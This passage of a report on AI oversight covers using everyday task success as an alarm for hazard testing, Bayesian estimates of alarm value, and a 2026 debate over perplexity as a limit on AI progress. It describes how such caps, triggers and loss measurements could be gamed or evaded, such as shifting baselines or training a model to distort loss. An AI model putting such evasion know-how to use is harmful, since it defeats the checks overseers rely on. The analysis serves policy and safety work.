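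When the alarm sounds, somebody first checks that the grader and the tools haven't changed. The company then gives both versions a short hazard test, perhaps two days of automated hacking tasks and biology questions with the safeguards off. If the current version does clearly better, the company starts the full test at once. Some events, such as a new underlying model, a powerful new tool, or training on security exercises, should trigger the hazard test without an alarm. The full tests also go ahead on schedule, even if the alarm hasn't sounded.

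### What an alarm is worth, and what silence is worth

Suppose, again with invented rates, that hacking ability jumps in 10% of quarters. The trigger catches 80% of the jumps, and it also sounds in 20% of the quarters without one. The chance that an alarm means a jump is

$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.80}{0.10 \times 0.80 + 0.90 \times 0.20} = 0.31$$

More than two-thirds of alarms are false, but an alarm raises the chance of a jump from 10% to 31%, which easily justifies two days of testing. Without an alarm, the chance falls to 2.7%.

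If the trigger catches only 30% of jumps, the chance that a jump has occurred is 14% after an alarm and 8.9% without one, so the company would know hardly more than it did before it built the trigger. After four quarters without an alarm, the chance that the company has missed at least one jump is about 10% with the better trigger and 31% with the worse one.

How many jumps a real trigger would catch depends on how closely gains in everyday success and gains in hacking move together. For a rough estimate, suppose that both follow bell curves, that a "jump" is a hacking gain in the top tenth, and that the trigger still goes off in 20% of quarters without a jump.

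| Correlation between gains | Jumps caught | Chance of a jump after an alarm | Chance after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 30% | 14% | 8.9% |
| 0.27 | 37% | 17% | 8.0% |
| 0.51 | 58% | 24% | 5.5% |
| 0.73 | 80% | 31% | 2.7% |

The correlation of 0.73 is about what the data of Ren and colleagues imply between a typical benign benchmark and a test of hacking knowledge. The 0.51 comes from the hypothetical chain of three links, and the 0.27 from the illustration for a narrow group of leading models. Each figure either describes differences between models or is a guess. The trigger depends on the correlation between *gains* in everyday success and *gains* on hacking tests within one deployed system, which no study described here has measured. The company could begin to estimate it by recording both gains each time it runs a full test, but with four tests a year it would take a long time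 to learn much.

After an alarm, a clean result on the cheap hazard test is no reason to postpone the next full test. Suppose the cheap test detects 70% of jumps, wrongly reports one 10% of the time, and makes errors that are independent of the alarm's. After an alarm from the better trigger, the chance of a jump is 31%. That rises to 76% if the cheap test reports a jump and falls to 13% if it doesn't, which is still above the 10% the company started with.

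The trigger's main benefit is that it can start a full test sooner. If a jump can happen at any point in a 13-week quarter, the company waits 6.5 weeks on average before the next full test begins. Suppose that when a jump sets off an alarm, the alarm comes two weeks later and the company acts on it. The table shows the average wait, and what happens if the company decides it can now test half as often.

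| Full tests | No trigger | Trigger catches 30% | Trigger catches 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every 13 weeks | 6.5 weeks | 5.1 weeks | 2.8 weeks |
| Every 26 weeks | 13 weeks | 9.7 weeks | 4.1 weeks |

Even a poor trigger helps if the company keeps testing every quarter. If the company tests half as often because it has a trigger, a good trigger still leaves it better off than quarterly tests alone (4.1 weeks against 6.5), but a poor one leaves it worse off (9.7 weeks). To break even, the trigger has to catch about 59% of jumps. Nobody knows whether a trigger based on everyday success would catch that many, so for now it can justify adding tests but not cutting scheduled ones.

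### The argument over perplexity

In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic argued in public about whether one general measure could tell AI companies when to hold back. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed *perplexity*, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. If a model gives probability $p_i$ to the $i$-th piece of a text with $N$ pieces, its *loss* and its perplexity are

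$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i, \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{L}$$

A better model has a lower loss. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and that models began to solve open maths problems once the loss fell to about 0.76. OpenAI measures this loss on its own private code, which it keeps out of training. This drop in loss means that the typical probability given to the correct next piece of code rose from about 37% to 47%.

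Pachocki wants companies to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and to cross each one only once they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a similar call a week later. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes their call as requiring safeguards before each step up.

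Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and published its loss curve. Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after *pretraining*, the long first stage in which it learns to predict text. But loss doesn't reflect the reinforcement learning that follows. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists some of Kaplan's figures, with general ability measured on Anthropic's capability index.

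| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has the best loss of the four but scores 12 points lower than o3. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gap between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning. Three versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. The loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, according to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026), although the models improved enormously over those nearly three years.

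This objection is decisive for a deployed system. When Cursor trains Composer on its users' reactions, or a company gives its assistant better tools, everyday success changes but pretraining loss does not. Loss is useful earlier, because a developer can measure it before a new model has any users.

There is still a good case for general measures, including loss. A sudden improvement in general ability is a reason to look for dangers that nobody has built a test for, whereas a hacking test can only detect hacking ability. Loss also has no obvious ceiling yet, and Lorica notes that it has remained useful while many benchmarks became obsolete. Two METR employees welcomed OpenAI's figures. One thinks loss is a much better basis for limits than computing power, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently.

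The objection is that a general measure doesn't show which dangers come with a given score. Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity is detached from tests a developer could act on. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom thezvi quotes, says that "Not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where". A limit on loss might therefore be far above or far below the level at which a model becomes dangerous.

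Even before reinforcement learning, loss is an imperfect measure of general ability. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, prove that it can be a poor way to choose between models. One reason is that loss rewards confidence as well as accuracy. Suppose two models take a test of yes-or-no questions. The first assigns the right answer a probability of 51% every time, so it always picks correctly, and its loss is 0.67. The second assigns the right answer a probability of 99% on nine questions out of ten and 40% on the tenth. It gets a tenth of the questions wrong, yet its loss is only 0.10.

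Kaplan also worries that if companies agreed to cap only pretraining, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning. The post, as quoted in The Rupture Brief, says this may be "a more dangerous path". Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) add in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that companies would keep discovering better training methods during a cap without using them, so progress could jump if a company broke the limit. The three, who write for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, still support the proposal as one part of a larger set of limits, and they want a third party to judge compliance.

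These objections are stronger against a cap than against a trigger for testing. A company that reaches a cap has to stop training, so it has a strong reason to evade it. If reaching the same number only meant two days of hazard tests, the company would have little reason to evade it, and a badly chosen number would do little harm. General measures are most risky when a company uses a low score as a reason *not* to test. METR's draft allows this for models well behind the leaders, but guards against the risk with separate hazard benchmarks and the rule about biological and chemical data.

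Kaplan's alternative is to track overall ability together with the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. The last of these resembles Anthropic's capability trajectory. Kaplan also raises the idea of outside evaluators working inside the companies.

### Gaming, privacy and cost

Perplexity is easy to manipulate. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. A subtler manipulation would be hard to spot. If a company trained its model to give a probability of one in ten billion to some harmless text that makes up a thousandth of the test, the loss would rise by about 0.023, which is most of the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5.

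Each company also measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of the curves but not their levels. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a shared test, and somebody would probably notice the most blatant cheating. Auditors who read the training data and methods might catch subtler cases. It may be harder to agree on what counts as cheating when a company has an ordinary engineering reason to change how it splits text into pieces.

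One advantage of using everyday success as a trigger for testing is that a company has little reason to understate it, because it wants to tell customers that its assistant is getting better. The company can still manipulate the trigger, for example by raising the alarm level after the success rate nearly reaches it, dropping tasks on which the assistant improved, or moving the baseline from January's version to a more recent one. To prevent this, the company can write down the tasks, the baseline and the alarm level beforehand, and give control of them to somebody who isn't responsible for releases. An outside auditor could then rerun the saved tasks.

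Live telemetry requires a grader to read customers' work, and many business customers forbid that or don't let the company keep their data. The saved tasks require only a few hundred volunteers. For live use, the trigger requires only totals, which the company can protect with *differential privacy*, adding random noise so that a total reveals almost nothing about any one person. If each customer can change a weekly count by at most one, a fairly strict setting adds noise of about 14 successes either way, or 0.14 percentage points among 10,000 customers. If one customer could contribute 50 sessions, the noise would have to be 50 times as large, about seven points, which would hide the signal. The company should therefore count one randomly chosen session per customer.

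The trigger costs little compared with what developers already spend on safety. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring, introduced after the Hugging Face break-in, adds about 20% to its computing needs. Running two versions on 400 tasks a week would be a trivial expense for a large developer, but a small company would notice it, along with the staff time needed to check alarms and replace tasks that have become too easy.

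Hazard tests are also becoming cheap to run in some fields, which weakens the case for any proxy. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy, a dozen runs would take around $2,000 in computing, not counting the cost of building the range. A company with access to such a test could run a small version on every major checkpoint, without waiting for everyday success to rise. A proxy would save the most in biology, where the direct test can be a year-long trial with human novices, but everyday success is also the weakest guide there because so much depends on how well people can do the lab work.
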